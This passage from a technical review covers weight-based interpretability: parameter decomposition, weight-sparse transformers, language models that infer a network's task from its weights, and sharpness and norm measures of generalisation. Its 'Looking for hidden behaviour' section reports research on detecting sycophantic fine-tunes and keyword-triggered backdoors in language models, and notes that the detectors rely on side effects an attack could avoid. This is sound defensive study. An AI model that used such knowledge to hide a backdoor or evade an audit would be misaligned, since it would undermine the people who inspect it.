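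The strict condition also rules out a decomposition that would be useless for explaining generalisation. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate part for each training input that only reproduces the network's output on that input and is labelled unimportant on all others. This lookup table would pass a test that removed all the unimportant parts together, although it would not explain what the network does on new inputs. It fails the strict condition because the unimportant parts may stay switched on, and they then interfere. For the same reason, if one set of parts is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

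Perfect robustness is an unrealistic standard, because an optimiser can exploit random noise even in parts of the network that really are unused. When measuring robustness, the researchers limit this by making the optimiser use the same r values for a whole batch instead of tailoring them to each input. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

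Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the token vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for its 24 matrices, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token position.

The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 when all the pieces were kept and only the leftover part was removed, and to 2.84 with random ablations. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. That is a large loss of ability, although a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 did about as badly by the same measure. The decomposition also withstood only weak searches for harmful ablations. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Many pieces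 marked as unimportant must therefore matter in some combination.

For a given number of active parts, VPD preserved the model's performance better than transcoders did, partly because VPD trains on the final output and standard transcoders train on each layer's activations. The advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, though VPD still did better when evaluated on an objective it hadn't trained on. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number VPD used hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones.

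Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct account in either case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that uses several steps of logic. A cross-layer transcoder can match the network's outputs with a sum of one-step computations, even though the network doesn't compute them that way.

VPD offers something new for attention layers, where researchers have usually studied one head at a time. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits each head's query-key matrix:

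W_QK = Σ_c Σ_c′ v_c (u_c · u_c′) v_c′ᵀ

Here c runs over query pieces, c′ runs over key pieces, and the dot product uses only the part of each u that belongs to the head. So an attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces, and the same pair can contribute to the scores in several heads.

In the model's second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a query piece and a key piece that are active on nearly every token. The pair also directs most of the layer's other heads towards recent tokens, and removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to those tokens. The same query piece also pairs with another key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Different heads use this second pair to attend to such boundaries at different distances. Because each mechanism spans several heads, studying one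 head would reveal only part of it.

A third pair detects "it" followed by a verb like "is" or "seems". The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, a flaw in the mechanism itself that a neat label would hide.

### Tracing and editing predictions

The researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influences later ones, so that they could follow a prediction through the whole model. They asked why the model predicts "her", with a probability of 0.586, after "The princess lost". The resulting graph contains 150 pieces. One pathway carries a female attribute from "princess" to the next position through attention, and another responds to the verb "lost" by making pronouns more likely. Removing one attention piece on the first pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his".

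A search without adversarial ablation found a graph with only six pieces, on almost the same two pathways. Keeping just these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. Adversarial ablation of the pieces outside this small graph, however, cut the probability to below 0.0005, so the other 144 pieces do matter. The six pieces can produce the right answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other answers.

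The simpler test can be badly misleading, as a prompt with brackets shows. After `< u , v`, the model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. Removing a few attention pieces from the second layer of the full model reduced this to 0.015. But when the researchers kept only the pieces in their graph and removed the same attention pieces from that graph, the probability stayed close to 1. Someone relying on that test would have concluded that this layer's attention played no part in the prediction.

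These graphs show how much pieces influence one another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could run the graph in place of the model. The researchers also studied only a few simple prompts and didn't try to explain all 150 pieces.

They did show that editing a piece can be a useful way to change the model. One piece in the third layer responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They left its reading direction alone and changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They made the edit without training, using their understanding of what the piece does.

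Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to a weight matrix, still did better than the manual edit when it had enough data. With 947 examples, it changed emoticons with fewer side effects on both nearby words and unrelated text. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby words but more on unrelated text. The researchers had also picked a behaviour for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces, so the manual edit is a proof of concept.

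### Making the weights sparse

Researchers can also train a model to have simpler weights, rather than search for simple parts in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so most pairs of neurons had no direct connection through which they could interfere with each other.

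They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type.

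Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of a dense model. Changing the quote type in the sparse model also changed the dense model's choice of closing quote.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August 2026, get sparse connections from an existing dense model much more cheaply. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, choosing A and B to minimise

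E‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of activations h, with a limit on the number of non-zero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one path with few connections at either end.

When they replaced one matrix at a time, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, their method matched the accuracy of trained replacements using less than 1% of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. In their tests on GPT-2, the original form of VPD didn't reconstruct the model well enough for them to compare circuits. Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder because small errors accumulated. Retraining the non-zero entries reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44, about the same as a model with the same number of weights trained sparsely from scratch. But retraining changes the weights, so the result is no longer strictly a decomposition of the original model.

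Sparse models also make it realistic to ask what a single weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score the rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied:

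recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

CE₀ is the intact model's loss, CE_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_f is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. If removing a weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A good rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, and recovery must be low when the weight is kept only where the rule doesn't apply.

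They then tested the rules on ten new samples of text. About 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a rule that held reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for the dense model Pythia-70m. The rules can make an account based on activations more precise. For example, one neuron responded to numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights had separate rules for one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does then.

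### Predictions about unfamiliar inputs

Most of this work is meant to help predict behaviour on a new distribution but hasn't been shown to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the difficulty of such predictions as a reason to move beyond activation-based methods, but they don't test whether VPD makes them easier. Their closest test used the bracket prompt. Their graph suggested that the model didn't need the comma before closing the bracket, so they checked whether it would predict `>` straight after `< u`. It did, with a probability of 0.119, the highest of any token. They inferred this correctly from the mechanism, but it concerned one more position in the same prompt rather than a new distribution.

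The rules for single weights held on new text from the same source, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave other sources for future work. Yan and colleagues also tested their circuits on held-out examples of familiar tasks. When they fitted the sparse matrices without activations, the product was closer to the original weights (a relative error of 0.366, against 0.415 with them, when three-quarters of the entries were zero), but the model performed worse on ordinary text. These results hint at a difficulty with going out of distribution, since a decomposition that favours typical activations leaves larger errors on the unusual ones that matter there.

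A circuit can also be small, readable and accurate on the data used to find it, but make wrong predictions on other data. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's method on sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in each sentence had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 found a circuit that met the accuracy target, but many of these were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

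This is the same ambiguity as in the cow and grass example, except that the model had learned the right rule and the explanation failed to capture it. Drori even found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with over 95% accuracy. Drori attributes this to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. In a comment on the work, a parameter decomposition researcher recommended random or adversarial ablation as a remedy, for the same reason that VPD uses it.

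The clearest successful prediction comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested it on the full model instead of the circuit. Their sparse model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested. In its circuit, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But if a nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average is also 0.1, so they predicted that the model would mistake it for a flat one.

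The prediction was correct. The model closed only one bracket after long nested lists, and it closed two after a flat list when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness in ordinary ones. The researchers based the prediction on both the weights, which showed that the head takes an average, and the activations, which showed that the model uses the size of that average to represent depth.

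## How much can be learned from weights without running the network?

A network's weights and architecture together determine its behaviour on every possible input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. For example, the weights of Gao and colleagues' sparse model determined its error on long lists before anyone recorded an activation. But weights and architecture don't determine what the inputs stand for or which inputs will occur.

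A unit with weights (1, −1) that outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) could control a building's heating, where x₁ is the temperature people want and x₂ is the temperature of the room. If people want 21 degrees and the room is at 18, the unit outputs 3 and the heating comes on. If an installer swaps the two input wires in another building, an identical unit there turns the heating on only when the room is already too warm. Nobody could tell the two units apart by inspecting them, because their weights are the same.

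Knowing what the inputs mean is still not enough to say how well a network will do. The layer that approximates x² outputs 0 for every negative number, which anyone can work out from its weights. If it never receives a negative number, this doesn't matter. If half its inputs are negative, it is wrong half the time. In symbols, the expected loss is

R(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

The weights θ define the function f_θ, but they do not specify the distribution D of inputs and correct answers. Training does leave traces of its data in the weights, however, and much of the information people have recently read from weights is of this kind.

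### Naming a game from its weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could identify what small networks had learned to do from their weights printed as text. Four of the networks played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. The prompt, reproduced in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026), asked which game the network was trained on and allowed a single reply with no tools. Astra correctly named all four games. For Breakout, it was given 17,253 weights and stated its confidence as 99%. It also named the shape that each of three small image generators draws, although it sketched outlines and the generators draw filled shapes.

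Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the researchers for releasing complete logs, but notes that these results are seven correct answers on toy problems they designed themselves. The prompt also labelled each input channel by its role, such as agent, moving objects or obstacles. In Breakout, the agent's large weights lie along the bottom row, so the agent is probably a paddle, and few games have a paddle there.

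The network's shape makes its weights easier to interpret. Five channels of 100 cells feed 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer, and each belongs to a known cell and a known kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted these weights as a heatmap with three lines of code, and thinks a person could recognise at least three of the games from it.

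The heatmap is informative because the gradient for the weight from input j to unit i is δᵢxⱼ, so training doesn't change that weight when xⱼ is zero. If no ball ever enters a cell, the weights from that cell's ball input keep their small starting values. As Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the first layer is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared in training.

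Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the test three times per game. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were each right 12 times out of 12, but both did no better than chance when the weights within each matrix were shuffled. Willison had seen a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, name three of the games while running on a laptop, but in Goworek and colleagues' 132 attempts it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

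They also trained networks on three games of their own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra named this game in all three runs. A network from an earlier, much shorter training run used only six of the nine holes. Astra correctly identified those six but mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

Its accounts of how the games work were much worse. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a game where an asteroid has to dodge a spaceship's bullets, it did not identify the ship as their source, and it called the game Frogger. In a shooting game, it inferred in one run out of three that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because both actions have strong weights even though the player never leaves its row.

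Some of the missing facts aren't in the weights, although Goworek and colleagues treat these errors as a limit on Astra's reading. A game-playing network turns a board into an action, but the rules of the game determine what that action does and where the bullets come from. An ideal reader of the weights could discover that the network chooses "do nothing" next to a mole, but would still have to guess why that helps.

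When a language model writes a network's weights directly, language models can work out what the network does from those weights almost perfectly. Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated it into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Networks that have learned from data are rarely organised so neatly.

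### Familiar names for unfamiliar data

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a correct name shows that a model has followed the network's computation. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and had no tools. The prompt identified the input channels only as red, green and blue and gave no class names.

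For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence. It had found that the signs of the output weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, those four are vehicles and the other six are animals.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changes nothing in the computation, and accuracy stayed at 82%. Claude found the group of four at its new positions but still named the classes in the standard order. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

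In a second control, Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each of the network's arrays, which reduced accuracy to 7.78%. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but it didn't notice the scrambling. It still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence, partly because that dataset is so common. Ahmed ran each control only once.

The renumbering test shows where Claude got its names, but not that the names are impossible to recover. A better reader who knew what cars look like could work out which pixel patterns raise output 4 and recognise a car, without relying on the order of the classes. Ahmed concedes that following 125,000 weights by hand within one reply may be infeasible for anyone. Even a reader who managed this would be supplying the concept of a car, because the network contains only a rule for sorting arrays of numbers.

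Another of Ahmed's networks classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude found a feature for dark green that favours output 4 and named that output "frog". The feature does respond to greenness, but output 4 is the class for trees.

Claude was much better at facts about the training run. It inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, stores a running variance for each channel. By default, this variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update. If a channel's activations barely vary, its running variance will therefore be near 0.9³ = 0.729 after three updates, and Claude recognised this number.

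In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found a similar division in language models. Takehi and colleagues had given Astra the middle layers of three small transformers, trained on Python code, English and Japanese in Roman letters, and asked it to identify the language and the heads that copy earlier text. Astra could use Python here, and it found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, much like checking for an induction head. It got the language right in all six attempts, though with confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62. When Kundu ran a version of the test on new networks, Claude Opus 5.5 included the right copying head in all 15 runs but answered "English" every time. Copying is a property of the matrices, but little connects them to a particular language once the token vectors are removed.

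### Which questions the weights settle

Naming a dataset is a poor test of what weights determine, because a good guesser can do well without seeing the weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a benchmark that separates tasks by what determines the correct answer. WEBench has 210 tasks that involve reading, building, repairing or changing small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. It passed 1,218 of the 1,461 instances that counted, including 570 without running the network.

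| What fixes the correct answer | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Do two networks agree on every input in a given range? | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | Which fault of a given kind does this network have? | 256 of 271 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't receive | Merge two photo classifiers without losing accuracy on hidden photographs | 514 of 742 |

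In one task whose answer can be worked out from the weights, a network of about 20 units contains six counters, and Astra had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat. The answer can exceed 10¹³, while each permitted run covers only 1,024 steps. Astra found each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods by modular arithmetic. (If three counters repeat every 4, 9 and 25 steps, the whole pattern repeats every 900.) It solved all 20 instances without running the network. A result like this covers inputs and times that no experiment, including recording activations, could reach.

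Weights can also help with missing data, because some networks store statistics of their training inputs. Astra had to adapt a photo classifier to pictures in which some colour values were missing, without seeing any pictures. The first normalisation layer held the variance of each of 96 filters' outputs over the training photographs. For a filter w, this variance is

Var(w·x) = wᵀΣw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the colour values. The filters are known, so each variance gives a linear equation for Σ. Suppose two neighbouring values each have variance 4 and a filter that adds them has variance 14. Then 14 = 4 + 4 + 2c, so their covariance c is 3. If the first value is missing, the best linear estimate is its mean plus 3/4 of the second value's deviation from its own mean. Astra solved the 96 equations and wrote the resulting estimate into the first layer, and 49 of 50 instances passed.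 The method needs no new photographs, but it does assume that they will resemble the training ones.

Of the 243 failures, 228 were on tasks that depend on unseen data, but at least some of these could have been solved without it. In one task, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. In all ten instances it used the average of the two breeds' weights or something close to it, and all ten failed. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its own breed, 2 for the similar breed and 7 for an unrelated one. Averaging gives the merged class a score of 6, so the classifier picks the unrelated breed. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature gives a score of at least 10 if the features are never negative. This rule passed eight of the ten instances. Astra also found it, without seeing any photographs, once the prompt mentioned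 that the features are never negative.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared models given the same information on 15 photograph instances from tasks on which the original Astra had done badly. The original passed one, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Part of that gap comes from choosing instances that the original had failed, but the tasks were evidently solvable. The 69% success rate on unseen data therefore depends on the skill of the model tested as well as on what the weights contain. The benchmark also can't show whether the difficulty comes from the data being unseen or the weights being learned, because every network supplied for the unseen-data tasks had learned its weights, while most networks for the exactly solvable tasks came from a program.

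For generalisation, weights can thus support a proof about every input in a range, and sometimes a reconstruction of what the training inputs were like. They can't by themselves give the network's accuracy on new data, since two test sets with different correct answers would give the same weights different scores. (Statistics of the weights may still correlate with accuracy among networks trained on similar tasks.)

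### Looking for hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know which input will trigger bad behaviour has the most to gain from reading weights. Takehi and colleagues tried this with pairs of fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M models. In each pair, one model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with the user. Astra could analyse the weights in Python but not run the models, and all four of its attempts to identify the sycophantic model failed. Honnibal (2026) reports in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the researchers then let Astra see attention patterns on up to 16 texts of its choice, though not the models' outputs. With these patterns, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

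Attention patterns follow from the weights and the text, so Astra gained only the ability to choose texts on which a sycophantic model might behave differently and to have the patterns calculated. The patterns weren't strictly necessary, because in Kundu's version Claude Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic model in six runs out of six using only the weights, vocabulary and token vectors. Token vectors connect directions in the weights to words, so they provide some of the meaning that the other matrices lack. However, the two studies used different fine-tuned models, so the vectors may not explain the difference in results.

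Detecting that a model has something wrong with it can be much easier than finding out what. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, and one model in each pair learned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without code. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, and in seven of ten, which could be luck, when they came at the end. It never found the keyword. Its best clue was that some very rare tokens had trained vectors in the poisoned model but seemingly untouched ones in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. As with the unused cells in the game networks, the weights showed which inputs had occurred in training but not what part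 they played.

Training a model to read weights gives similar results on a smaller scale. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. The model first learned to reproduce the transformers' outputs with 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code carried out the steps between matrix multiplications. When it had to compute a whole multilayer perceptron block in one pass, its accuracy did not rise above 45%, which it could have reached without using the block's weights.

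A second version answered questions about oddities in the weights, such as unusually strong connections. Its training included no backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular input triggers. It still rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time for one kind of attack, and 81% of the time across four kinds. At a threshold that caught 94% of networks with the first kind of backdoor, it flagged 20% of clean ones. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical side effects of backdoors rather than their mechanism, so an attack that takes another route through the network is harder to spot.

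*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested a wider range of skills with 42 tasks. On ten tasks that did not allow running the network, such as finding induction heads, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. In other tasks, an AI had to decide whether a language model had never learned a skill or had learned it but could not use it because of a fault. The three Claude models did no better than guessing. This distinction matters for generalisation because a blocked skill could reappear on an unfamiliar prompt.

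Running a network, even on irrelevant text, can reveal what is hard to read from its weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference between their activations on the first few tokens of random text is enough to identify the subject, so an auditor doesn't have to guess it. Adding this difference to the model's activations makes it write text like the fine-tuning data. A backdoor that stays inactive until a rare keyword appears might leave no such trace, and then the auditor would need the keyword or a better way to read the weights.

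## Which properties of the weights predict generalisation?

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistics of the weights that might correlate with accuracy on new data among networks trained on similar tasks. Most measure how large the weights are, how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, or how strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs.

### Norm, sharpness and spectrum

The simplest candidate is the weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights:

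‖w‖ = √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)

Weight decay, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights during training, often improves test performance. But the norm may still be a poor predictor of generalisation, because a penalty can help in one setting even if networks with smaller norms don't generalise better across many settings.

Sharpness is calculated from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At a minimum, a small change v in the weights raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. The largest eigenvalue of H gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace adds up the curvature in all directions. The usual argument that flat minima generalise better is that they take less information to describe. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces this argument to work from the 1990s. If changing a weight from 0.7312 to 0.7 barely affects the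 loss, one digit is enough to record it, and a solution with a short description should be less likely to have memorised chance features of the data.

Spectral measures use the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so in a plain ReLU network the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a change in the input. If two layers have spectral norms of 3 and 2, a change of length 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.6. Theorists have proved bounds on test error that grow with this product. Another measure, the path norm, multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root.

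### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most definitions of sharpness are flawed because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore leaves the network's function and generalisation unchanged.

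The smallest example has one weight in each layer, so the output is w₂ ReLU(w₁x). Let w₁ = w₂ = 1, let the only training input be x = 1 with a target of 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The loss is zero, and the Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with a largest eigenvalue of 2. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves the output at 1 and the loss at zero, but raises the hidden activation from 1 to 10. The Hessian's rows become (0.01, 1) and (1, 100), and its largest eigenvalue rises to 100.01. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.005 with the original weights and to 0.5 with the new ones.

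In general, this rescaling divides second derivatives within the first layer by 100 and multiplies those within the second by 100. Dinh and colleagues prove that a suitable factor can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss doesn't help. They prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, except those where a whole layer is zero, because the region stretches along all the rescaled copies.

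The weight norm has the same problem, as does the raw size of hidden activations. Other symmetries cause less trouble. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including swapping two neurons together with their connections. This swap only reorders the weights, so it changes neither the norm nor the Hessian's eigenvalues.

The objection doesn't show that sharpness and generalisation are uncorrelated in the networks that training produces, since training may never reach the strangely scaled copies. It shows that raw sharpness can't be what makes a network generalise. One remedy is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight, which replaces H with

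H̃ = diag(|w|) H diag(|w|)

In the example, both rows of H̃ are (1, 1) before and after rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that corrections that work only for whole-layer rescaling can still fail when someone rescales individual neurons. Weighting every entry separately, as here, handles both kinds of rescaling.

### A comparison of 10,000 networks

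Early studies of such measures typically compared a handful of networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set contained 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three options each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because differences in that loss would have helped to predict the generalisation gap.

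They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A second score averages τ over small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, which makes it harder for a measure to score well just by tracking a setting that affects generalisation. A measure that depended on a network's depth and was otherwise random would get 0.362 on the first score but only 0.11 on the second.

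| Measure | All networks | One setting varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. The best measure in the table is the largest change, relative to each weight, that the network can withstand in the worst direction before its training error reaches 10%. It still ranked roughly a quarter of pairs incorrectly.

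Dropout was one reason why norms predicted generalisation poorly. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but also made the weights larger. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, and that their controls are just a small step towards showing what causes what.

Sharpness can also fail as an explanation in much simpler networks. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, they proved that flatness implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, and algorithms that seek flat solutions found ones that generalised badly. In a third group, such solutions also existed, but the algorithms still found ones that generalised well, so something other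 than flatness must have guided them.

### Measuring exponents

Two other approaches measure exponents, which rescaling a layer doesn't affect. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, looks at all the eigenvalues s of WᵀW (the squares of the singular values of W) rather than only the largest. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, these eigenvalues normally stay within a limited band. In trained networks, they often have a long tail that roughly follows a power law:

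p(s) ∝ s^(−α)

Eigenvalues around 100 are a hundredth as common as those around 10 when α = 2, and a ten-thousandth as common when α = 4, measured by density. The tool's developers interpret a smaller α, down to about 2, as a sign that the layer has learned more of the correlations in its data.

Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 and leaves α unchanged, but rescaling neurons by different amounts can still change the distribution of eigenvalues. Computing α requires no data, so it can be done even when a developer releases a model without its training set. For the same reason, α can't show whether the correlations a layer has learned will hold in the test data.

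The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate a minimum is, meaning how freely the weights can move without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from logarithmic factors. If the loss is w², it stays below ε for weights between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If it is w⁴, this range shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second derivative is zero at the minimum of both w⁴ and w⁶, but λ distinguishes them because it is 1/6 for w⁶. For an ordinary minimum with d weights, in which every direction curves upwards, λ is d/2. Degenerate minima have smaller values.

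The two-weight network from the rescaling example has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero along a curve. The region where the loss is below ε is a strip around this curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1. The strip is narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), but it shrinks at the same rate as ε decreases, so λ is the same in both places.

Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, a predictor that averages over all plausible weights has an expected excess loss of about λ/n after n training examples, where λ is a global version of the coefficient. If λ is 500 and n is 10,000, the expected excess loss is about 0.05. Ordinary training finds a single setting of the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. No one can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by changing the weights in small, noisy steps near the solution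 and recording how much the loss rises. The estimate therefore depends on the data and the choice of steps.

### Recent tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that being unaffected by rescaling isn't enough for a measure to predict generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a 50-layer network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With a standard optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error hardly differed between the three versions.

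Jiang and colleagues had found a modest positive correlation for the path norm. That is compatible with these results, because a measure can rank more than half of all pairs correctly and still vary enormously for reasons unrelated to test error. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, rising with Adam and slowly falling with the other optimiser.

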